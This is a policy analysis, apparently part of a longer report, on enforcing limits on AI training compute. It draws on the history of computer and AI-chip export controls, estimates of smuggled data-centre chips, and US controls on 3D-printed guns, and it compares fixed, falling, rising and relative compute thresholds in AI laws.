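Sales channels had already let controlled computers through in the 1990s. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for the American company Sun Microsystems sold a fast computer without a licence, and it ended up at a Chinese military research institute. Sixteen IBM machines reached the laboratory that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, after the United States had refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work. American officials recovered the Sun computer within the year, but they negotiated for two years before Russia moved the IBM machines to a civilian centre in the same town.

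Goodman and colleagues used their six features to derive a lower bound for any sensible limit, below which controls would cost too much and be too easy to get round. They put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and 16,000 before 2000. They based it on machines about two years old, because a new model takes that long to spread and reach the second-hand market.

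Military uses set the upper bound. One group of weapons research programs needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including defence against cruise missiles, needed about 10,000. A limit set in 1995 could therefore lie between 5,000 and 7,000. *Building on the Basics* forecast that the lower bound would exceed the needs of the weapons research programs within about two years and those of the military operations before the end of the decade. The study provided much of the basis for the policy Clinton announced in October 1995, which raised the civilian limit for China and Russia to 7,000.

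When desktop computers reached 7,000 MTOPS, the government lost its means of preventing the weapons research that needed that speed, even though the research was still dangerous. Goodman and colleagues point out that once a computer of a certain speed has solved a problem, any comparable computer can solve it again.

Faster consumer chips raise the lower bound for a limit on AI hardware, and better algorithms reduce the upper bound. If consumer chips get 1.4 times faster each year and the compute requirement falls threefold, the lowest of the main rates given earlier, the gap between the bounds shrinks by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap closes in a little over three years. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, that gap closes in about two years.

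### How the AI chip rules reached gaming cards

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Gaming cards lacked the fast connections, so they were exempt. Nvidia then made versions of its data-centre chips for China with slower connections and almost the same speed. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection test and relied on two other measures:

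total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Multiplying by the bit length removes most of the advantage of choosing one precision over another. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 660 trillion 8-bit ones. Either figure gives a TPP of about 5,285. The chip's area is about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is 5,285 / 609, or about 8.7.

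The strictest part of the rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from selling several small, efficient chips in place of one large one. The RTX 4090 met both criteria, so a rule written for data-centre chips also covered a gaming card.

The rule treats chips more leniently if their makers did not design or market them for data centres. The density test doesn't apply to them, and they need a licence only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Even then, exporters can ask for an exception. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this as partial access for Chinese buyers.

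In December 2023 Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D for China, a version of the RTX 4090 redesigned to stay under the US export limit, with about a tenth fewer working cores. The card performs 294 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,707, or 98% of the limit. Its performance density is 7.7, so the United States would have restricted the same chip if Nvidia had sold it for data centres.

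The RTX 5090D followed in January 2025. Nvidia advertises it at 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Halving that figure, as for the RTX 5090 earlier, and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 4,750, or 99% of the limit. The unrestricted RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700. The 5090D kept the same memory and graphics hardware, so people who bought it for games lost very little.

In April 2025, export controls began to cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. They targeted the H20, a data-centre chip with a TPP of only 2,368 that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had legally imported about 220,000 H100e of H20s before then, worth almost $18 billion. Press reports gave the new bandwidth limit as 1,400 gigabytes a second. The RTX 5090D exceeded that limit, and in August 2025 a second version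 appeared with 1,344 gigabytes a second and less memory.

In July 2025 the United States lifted its restriction on the H20, which had lasted about three months, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the United States opened the way for sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, officials now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. This policy covers only direct exports from the United States, and most other sales of such chips to China remain forbidden.

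Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that the licences require sellers to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote use. Shipments to China can't exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips have to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can check most of these conditions once the chips are in China, because a buyer can hide behind a shell company or pass the chips on.

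By one estimate, the policy could let China buy just under a million H200s. The Chinese government may not want that many, since it has reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. Chinese companies can also rent access to powerful chips in other countries without importing them. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access.

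### What each measure catches and misses

The next table uses Nvidia's published specifications. TPP and density are calculated as above.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 GB | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 GB | 1,344 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 GB | 4,000 |
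| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 141 GB | 4,800 |

TPP measures processing speed, so it is a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them. The 2023 rule restricted the RTX 4090 but not the H20, which has less than half the TPP but four times as much memory and reads it four times as fast. With a model whose weights take up 16 gigabytes, the H20 could generate up to 250 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 60 on the RTX 4090.

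A limit on performance density covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system, but not large chips that are slow for their size. The H20 is as big as an H100 but has most of its arithmetic capacity switched off, so its density is low even though its memory makes it valuable.

A limit on bandwidth covers the H20 but does little to slow training on gaming cards. The second version of the RTX 5090D has a quarter less bandwidth than the first but the same total processing performance (TPP). Memory size is the better test of a card's ability to run models, but it is also the easiest feature to change after the sale. IAPS cites reports of Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with larger memory chips and rebuild the cards for data centres.

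Classifying chips by intended market separates gamers from AI companies at the moment of sale, but doesn't control how buyers use the chips afterwards. Nvidia's software licence forbids the use of many gaming cards in data centres, but a buyer who plans to break export rules is unlikely to respect it. The distinction between AI chips and ordinary processors is also fading. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how designers are adding circuits for AI arithmetic to CPUs, which brings some CPUs within the rules for AI chips.

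A government could combine all these measures, as the United States increasingly does. That would leave fewer gaps, but each measure added so far has covered more ordinary products and given manufacturers another threshold to design around.

### Could someone build a supercomputer from gaming cards?

IAPS examined whether Chinese organisations could replace restricted chips with gaming GPUs. It simulated purchases through 2035 in three scenarios:

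- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considers this likely if China struggles to make its own AI chips and American policy stays much the same.
- In the massive investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the United States would react, and uses it as an upper limit.
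- In the improved enforcement scenario, buyers have less access to legal imports and also have to rely on smuggling.

The study concludes that Chinese buyers could probably acquire millions of gaming GPUs this decade under the rules in force when it was written. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third, which would still leave hundreds of thousands of cards.

Gaming cards are attractive because a top card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offers three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. Much of that advantage disappears in large training runs, which IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to complete about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. The cards' shapes are also awkward for servers and their driver software is unsuitable, but IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome these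 problems.

The study, which predates GPT-5, found that such a stockpile would be enough to copy GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the study's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 gaming GPUs perform 10^19 operations a second, so they would need about 23 days to supply the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. This assumes that the GPUs lose no time exchanging data, and avoiding that loss would be the hardest part.

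IAPS found the stockpile less worrying for competition between countries, because it would amount to at most a fifth of the computing power China was likely to get from its own chips. That reasoning doesn't apply to a ban on a fixed capability, because ten thousand gaming GPUs, far fewer than in any of the scenarios, would reach the draft treaty's training cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

IAPS recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, keep the distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for now. IAPS knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't work around, and the RTX 4090D and 5090D support that judgement. It also recommends that BIS track where gaming cards go, refuse exceptions for blacklisted buyers and for any future card well suited to large AI jobs, and require exporters to investigate their customers. It recommends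 that Congress raise the agency's budget from $191 million to $223 million.

IAPS also asks manufacturers to cancel warranties and support for cards in data centres in the countries concerned, and to make gaming chips more distinct from data-centre chips. The design change looks more useful because a chip that can't work efficiently in a large group would hinder any buyer building a cluster, whatever they told the seller. Losing a warranty makes running thousands of cards more expensive, but it wouldn't stop a buyer who had no other source of chips.

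### How many data-centre chips leaked?

Smugglers have taken data-centre chips into China, even though these should be much easier to control than gaming cards. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

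Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with chips that left the legal supply chain. Court documents and press investigations describe a dozen cases involving about 282,000 H100e. The cases range from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Epoch AI then lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

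The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that known cases represent between 10% and 80% of all diverted chips, with a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the alleged total of 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million, but Epoch AI's median for this method is only 530,000 because the allegations are uncertain. Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so a mistake about either would change the result considerably.

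The second method starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Adding chips that bypassed these sellers and estimating sales for 2025 brings the median estimate to 700,000 H100e.

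Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI took much of its second method from that work, and an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk also built on it. CNAS (2025) also found 132 offers of restricted chips advertised openly on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

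Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large on a single route makes a total of several hundred thousand H100e quite plausible.

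### From export controls to a ban

Smuggled chips have sold for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Export controls have therefore worked partly like a heavy tax, which matters a great deal to a company that wants 100,000 chips but would matter much less to a group training one forbidden model in secret. At double the price, the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unregistered would cost $1 million instead of $500,000.

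A treaty that included China would have an advantage over export controls because sellers in China could no longer advertise openly and Chinese police could investigate them. The 660,000 H100e figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many chips would leak under such a treaty. It is a better guide to leakage in a country that stayed outside the treaty, or one whose government signed but tolerated smuggling. That many chips could also already be in unknown hands when a treaty began, enough for about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100e each.

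Governments can also undo their own controls. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the roughly one million H200s that the January 2026 policy could allow would give China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled in by the end of 2025. The decision traded off security against sales, as the threshold increases of the 1990s had. Governments would have to resist pressure to allow sales for as long as a ban lasted.

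Advance notice also weakens export controls. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the December 2024 rule. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese company Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Announcing enforcement in advance helps reduce illegal parking, as Kleiman argued, because drivers can't stockpile parking. People who expected a ban on gaming GPUs, however, could buy them while they were still legal.

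The gaming card rules held up better than the limits of the 1990s in one respect. The TPP limit of 4,800 for these cards stayed in place through two generations of faster products, and Nvidia slowed its cards for China instead of persuading the government to raise the limit. The 1990s limits applied to many computer makers in several countries, whereas one company dominates the market for fast gaming cards, so the government can probably enforce a cap on the speed of new cards at the factory.

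Such a cap would still leave a lot of computing power on sale. A card at the 4,800 limit is equivalent to about 0.3 H100e, so 53 of them would match the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unregistered. At around $2,500 each, they would cost about $130,000, roughly a quarter of the price of sixteen H100s. A government would have to restrict how many cards each person could own, as well as how fast the cards were, to keep a determined buyer below the treaty's limit.

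## What do 3D-printed firearms show about controls on things people can make at home?

Gaming cards come from factories, where a government can count them before anyone buys them. Most guns used to come from factories too. Licensed manufacturers stamped each one with a serial number, and dealers checked the buyer. Since 2013, people have also been able to make a working gun at home with a 3D printer, which builds plastic objects from a digital file. American officials call home-made guns "privately made firearms", but the press usually calls them "ghost guns" because they rarely have a serial number that police can trace.

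### From the first printed pistol to ready-made kits

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, founder of the American group Defense Distributed, published the files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic, and a video of himself firing it. Within days the State Department told him to take the files down because it considered the online release an unlicensed export of weapons data. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Wilson sued in 2015. In 2018 the government agreed to a settlement that would let him publish the files, but a federal judge blocked it after several states objected.

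The files stayed available throughout the dispute. *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) recorded 2,133 entries for printed gun designs on seven ordinary websites, many of them duplicates. More than 70 were for the Liberator and its variants. When a site changed its policy and removed files, users commonly moved them to another site.

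The early designs were unreliable, and few criminals used them. Walther (2014), in *Printing Insecurity*, judged that existing arms controls were adequate for printed guns, but warned that governments should watch the technology. That was a fair judgement for several years. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, searched news and police reports worldwide and found fewer than ten cases a year until 2020. Cases then rose sharply, partly because designs had improved. Some newer designs are hybrids, which combine printed parts with ordinary hardware that gun laws don't cover. Others are printed frames that people complete with factory-made gun parts.

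Gun kits spread much faster than printed guns. Companies sold the parts for a nearly finished gun, which American law didn't count as a firearm, so buyers needed no background check. According to The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, many kits took under 30 minutes to put together and required no more skill than assembling shop-bought furniture. One company, Polymer80, made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes from 2017 to 2021. That figure probably overstates Polymer80's share of all home-made guns, because a printed gun usually has no identifiable manufacturer.

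### How many home-made guns do police find?

The table combines two reports by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that traces guns for the police. The figures for home-made guns come from *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*, and the totals come from *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

| Year | Home-made guns traced | All crime guns traced | Share |
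|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 354,195 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 365,937 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 404,518 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

ATF thinks police recover many more home-made guns than they report, and attributes part of the reported rise to officers getting better at recognising them. Home-made guns made up a much larger share of recovered guns in California, where gun laws are strict. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimates that their share reached about 20% by 2021, though some of that growth may reflect enforcement of a 2019 law requiring owners to register home-made guns.

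ATF's count of home-made guns barely changed in 2023 because it includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire like a machine gun. The number of these devices almost doubled that year, from 2,924 to 5,816. Without them, the count fell by about 11%. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because another table in the same ATF report lists fewer conversion devices.

No national count separates printed guns from kits, and ATF did not improve its system for recording printed guns until August 2024. The best figures come from 20 cities studied by the advocacy group Everytown. Police there recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), a public radio report. Printed guns are still a small share of crime guns, but the number recovered grew about 1.8-fold a year, nearly the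 rate at which all home-made guns grew from 2017 to 2021. Printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest, probably because people who can easily get an ordinary gun have little reason to print one.

Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues found 186 cases involving 3D-printed firearms worldwide up to August 2023, of which 110 were in North America, 45 in Europe, 17 in Oceania, 10 in Asia and 4 in South America. The low figure for Asia is unreliable because the researchers searched mainly in English, German, Spanish and French. The earliest case was the arrest of a man in Japan in 2014. In 2021, police found a workshop with nine printers in the Netherlands and another with at least five in Finland. Anti-government forces in Myanmar reportedly used a hybrid design in the civil war.

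People had fired the guns in only eight of the 186 cases. The best-known shooting came later, in December 2024, when a man in New York allegedly used a printed gun to kill Brian Thompson, head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

### Controls on kits and parts

In August 2022 ATF began to treat gun kits as firearms if people could readily turn them into guns. Sellers needed a licence and had to add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. Anyone who could legally own a gun could still buy a kit and build one. Sales still fell heavily, which suggests that avoiding the check had mattered more to many customers than building a gun as a hobby.

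Lawsuits added to the pressure on kit sellers. Polymer80 and another large seller agreed to stop selling kits in a wide area around Philadelphia for four years, and Polymer80 closed the same year, according to Michigan Public's *'Ghost gun' maker goes dark* (2024). In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that the majority found the law covers at least some kits. The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* notes that the law may still not cover kits that take special tools or expertise to finish.

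Recoveries of home-made guns then fell in many places. The Trace found that they dropped by more than 23% in California between 2021 and 2023, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers stayed roughly level. So the drop was not just part of a general decline in gun crime. In 2023, recoveries of home-made guns fell by 8% in New York City and 19% in Washington, D.C. An Everytown study cited by the advocacy site The Smoking Gun found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 28% in 34 cities that year.

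The federal rule can't be given all the credit, because California and other states passed their own laws at about the same time. At least 17 states now regulate home-made guns. Even so, The Trace (2025) checked 12 online retailers known for selling kits and found at least four still offering them, probably illegally. Good Morning America reported that Baltimore police expected to need years to remove the ghost guns already on the street.

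The kit rule hardly affected printed guns, because their makers don't need a kit. Controls on individual parts affect them more, but only if the law covers the parts that are hard to make. American law requires a serial number only on the frame or receiver, the part that holds the others together, which a printer can make. Switzerland and Germany also control the barrel and the breech. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues found that guns with a printed frame and factory-made parts were common in the United States and much rarer in Europe, where most makers used hybrid designs. Hybrid designs avoid regulated parts but are generally less reliable. European law has therefore made home production harder and the guns less reliable, but it has not stopped production.

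### Controls on printers, files and owners

New York and California passed laws in 2026 to equip 3D printers with technology that stops them from printing guns, but neither state requires manufacturers to do anything yet. New York's governor signed its law on 27 May. A state working group must first study whether the technology can work.

California's law, signed on 26 September, depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), from a trade news site, reports that from July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the department decides whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible, and then has two years to write the rules. A year later, it would become illegal to sell printers without the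 technology. If the department approved a standard in mid-2027 and took the full two years, the sales ban would start in mid-2030. If no standard appears by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the requirement may never take effect.

An earlier, much stricter version of the bill would have made manufacturers certify every model and pay up to $25,000 per violation. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the final version exempts printers people already own, and that the blocking software might mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts. Supporters want to stop the guns from being printed in the first place. David Tobin, an industry consultant, doubts that the software can identify gun files accurately and objects to printers inspecting people's designs. He would rather have the police enforce existing laws against the guns.

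In November 2024 the Spanish company Print&Go launched a program that printer owners can install to block the printing of guns. It compares each print job with a database of known gun designs and uses AI to recognise the shapes of common parts. The program suits a school that wants to supervise its own printers, but an owner who wants to print a gun won't install it.

States have also created new crimes. New York's law covers the unlawful possession, sale or distribution of gun files, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026). The law also makes manufacturing major gun components without a licence a felony, according to City & State New York (2026). Colorado now treats a first offence of printing a gun or gun part as a misdemeanour and a second as a felony. These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

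Such crimes are hard to detect when they happen at home. ATF describes two printing cases in detail, and in both the makers had drawn attention in other ways. In Wisconsin, a convicted felon traded guns for drugs. In Ohio, police came across the sellers while investigating violent extremists. Someone who printed a single gun and told nobody would be much harder to find.

Buybacks, which helped in Australia, can backfire when people can make more of the product. One American said he had received $21,000 in gift cards for handing in printed guns and parts made from about $50 of materials. The organisers then changed the rules.

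### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Each of these controls has a rough equivalent for AI models.

| What governments controlled | Result for guns | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Users moved copies to other sites | Weights that are already public |
| Kits | Police recovered fewer home-made guns | Developers able to release weights |
| Hard-to-make parts | Makers turned to less reliable designs | Memory and fast chips |
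| Printers | No requirement in force | Monitors in chips or operating systems |
| Possession and use | Some arrests, effect unmeasured | Bans on keeping or running a model |

A model's weights save the user most of the difficult work, as a gun kit does, because someone else has already done the training, but they cost almost nothing to copy, like a design file. Polymer80's closure reduced the supply of guns because every new kit gun needed another box of parts from a seller. If an AI developer closed after releasing a dangerous model, people could still copy the weights. The most successful gun control therefore has an equivalent for AI only before the weights get out.

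After a model is released, memory is easier to control than the model itself, because copying a model doesn't copy the hardware needed to run it. Memory is like ammunition, which people with a printed gun still have to buy and which many countries let only licensed owners purchase. But every shot uses up ammunition, so a halt in sales would eventually disarm people who couldn't get more. A graphics card can run a model for years, and about 7 million people already own one with at least 24 GB of memory. Smaller models and quantisation also reduce the memory needed, whereas a better gun design still needs a cartridge for every shot.

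Data is a chokepoint only for training and fine-tuning. Public datasets are as easy to copy as gun files. The outputs of a strong private model are scarcer, but anyone who obtained a large collection of them could share it just as easily.

A government could make chip companies add monitoring to new GPUs much more easily than California could reach every printer maker. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues identified printers from 14 manufacturers in their cases, and hobbyists can build a printer themselves, but nobody can build a modern GPU at home. Detecting forbidden use would be harder on a GPU, though, because software can compare a gun part's shape with known designs, while a forbidden training run uses much the same arithmetic as a permitted one.

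The need for skill slowed the spread of printed guns more than the law did. About eight years passed between the Liberator and the sharp rise in cases, because the early designs were poor and printing took practice. Kits spread faster because a company had already done the hard part. Training a dangerous model at home would probably spread slowly at first, as printing did. Running one would spread more like kits, since users would only need to download the model and use a simple program.

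Home-made guns and dangerous AI models also differ in how much harm a single violation can do. A control that removes a quarter of home-made guns is worth having, but a ban on a catastrophically dangerous model may fail if even one person violates it.

American states passed their printer-blocking laws thirteen years after the Liberator and have yet to enforce them. If the compute needed for a fixed capability kept falling threefold a year, the lowest of the main estimates, it would fall about 1.6-million-fold in thirteen years. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start would take about 6 × 10^19 thirteen years later, which one gaming GPU could perform in roughly a week.

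## Should a compute threshold stay fixed or move?

If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a limit written in FLOP goes out of date unless someone changes it. Governments have so far written fixed thresholds into their AI laws and left updates for later.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | The Commerce Secretary, who had to review it regularly |
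| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | In force | The European Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | In force | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 | The legislature |

A delegated act is secondary law that the Commission adopts itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

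None of these laws bans models above its threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold has to notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and protect it against theft. It can also argue that the model is harmless enough to be exempt. A badly chosen threshold therefore does much less damage in these laws than in the draft treaty, where it determines whether training is legal.

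The update clauses don't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think this points to a group of models that changes over time, because the Act defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models. They also suspect that the Act's reference to hardware efficiency rests on a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

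Some rules add a test based on money. According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The compute needed to meet a cost test rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. If chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, $100 million buys 2.7 times as many FLOP after three years.

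### Four designs compared

Lawmakers can keep a compute threshold fixed, lower it as methods improve so that it still covers models with the same capabilities, or raise it as the largest training runs grow. They can also define it relative to the largest current runs or developers.

Suppose a government set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 because a model trained with that much compute had a capability the government wanted to control. Three years later, training a model with the same capability would take 1/27 as much compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 1/216 as much if it improves sixfold. Suppose also that the largest training run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, about the historical rate that Heim and Koessler report.

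| Design | Threshold after three years | Models covered | Compute the original capability then needs (3x / 6x a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | The frontier and a growing number of models behind it | 27 / 216 times less than the threshold |
| Lowered with efficiency | 3.7 × 10^23 at 3x, 4.6 × 10^22 at 6x | Every model with the original capability | Exactly the threshold |
| Raised fourfold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 | Only models near the frontier | 1,700 / 14,000 times less than the threshold |
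| Relative: within tenfold of the largest run | 6.4 × 10^26 | Only models near the frontier | 1,700 / 14,000 times less than the threshold |

A fixed threshold stops covering the capability it was set to catch, yet it covers more models every year because developers keep training larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will rise from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the world would spend on training, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their intervals contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The forecast is probably too low, since their database lists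 only notable models.

Lowering the threshold keeps the capability covered but reaches many more people. At MIRI's rate, performing 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 1,170 H100s, and interpolating in the earlier census suggests that about 600 owners have that many. If the threshold falls threefold a year, 43 H100s would be enough to cross it in 100 days after three years, and about 9,000 owners have that many. If it falls sixfold a year, five or six would be enough, and about 38,000 owners have that many. These counts assume that nobody buys another chip. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unregistered would cross the three-year threshold in 270 days at the threefold rate, or 34 days at the sixfold rate.

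A government that lowered its threshold on a schedule would also have to guess the rate. If it planned for threefold a year and the true rate was sixfold, its threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If the true rate was sixteenfold, the median of the catch-up estimates, the threshold would be about 150 times too high. If the schedule ran too fast, the rule would cover harmless work by universities and small companies.

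A rising threshold is much cheaper to enforce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 standard as a number meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. But developers would fall outside the rule while their models stayed as dangerous as before. MIRI puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at about a million dollars, so by the end of 2028 training a model with the original capability would cost about $370,000 at the lower rate of progress and $46,000 at the higher, even if chips got no cheaper.

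A relative threshold gives regulators the steadiest workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that, from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, with a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 35. But the threshold depends on a single training run. If a company trained a model with 100 times the compute of any other, every competitor's models would fall below the threshold, although they were no safer than before. Under a ban, the largest legal run couldn't grow, so the threshold would stay fixed.

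Rules based on the developer have a similar gap. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies, but it could also miss a secret project that has no revenue.

### The dilemma

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball rejected two of these paths. He argued that if the threshold rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability unobserved. Keeping it at 10^26 FLOP would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight.

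Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because less compute now produces the same risk, but also a reason to raise it, because more start-ups and academics would otherwise fall under the rules. They add that the threshold should fall no faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. It can fall more slowly if defences improve or society gets better at coping with a capability, because the same model then becomes less dangerous.

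That argument works for capabilities with a known defence, such as finding software flaws. It is much weaker for superintelligence, which the draft treaty is meant to prevent, because nobody has shown what adapting to it would involve. To prevent superintelligence, a government should plan on something close to the maximum speed.

The choice therefore depends on the rule's purpose. A government that wants early warning of new risks needs to see the largest training runs, and a rising or relative threshold would capture those at a bearable cost. A ban on a known capability needs a threshold that falls as the compute required for that capability falls. One law can contain both kinds of threshold. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. Combining them would keep routine reporting manageable,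 but the falling threshold would be no easier to enforce.

### Does training compute track risk well enough?

All four designs assume that training compute helps predict how dangerous a model is. Hooker (2024) doubts this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She points out that the US order and the EU Act set thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25, respectively, without explaining why. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and small models increasingly outperform large ones. One of her examples is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily beats Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

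Hooker's example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because it compares the models' parameter counts rather than their training compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24, a fivefold difference. Better data and methods can easily make up that gap within a year or so. Hooker's conclusion that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated still holds, but her evidence doesn't show that compute is uninformative among models built at the same time with similar methods.

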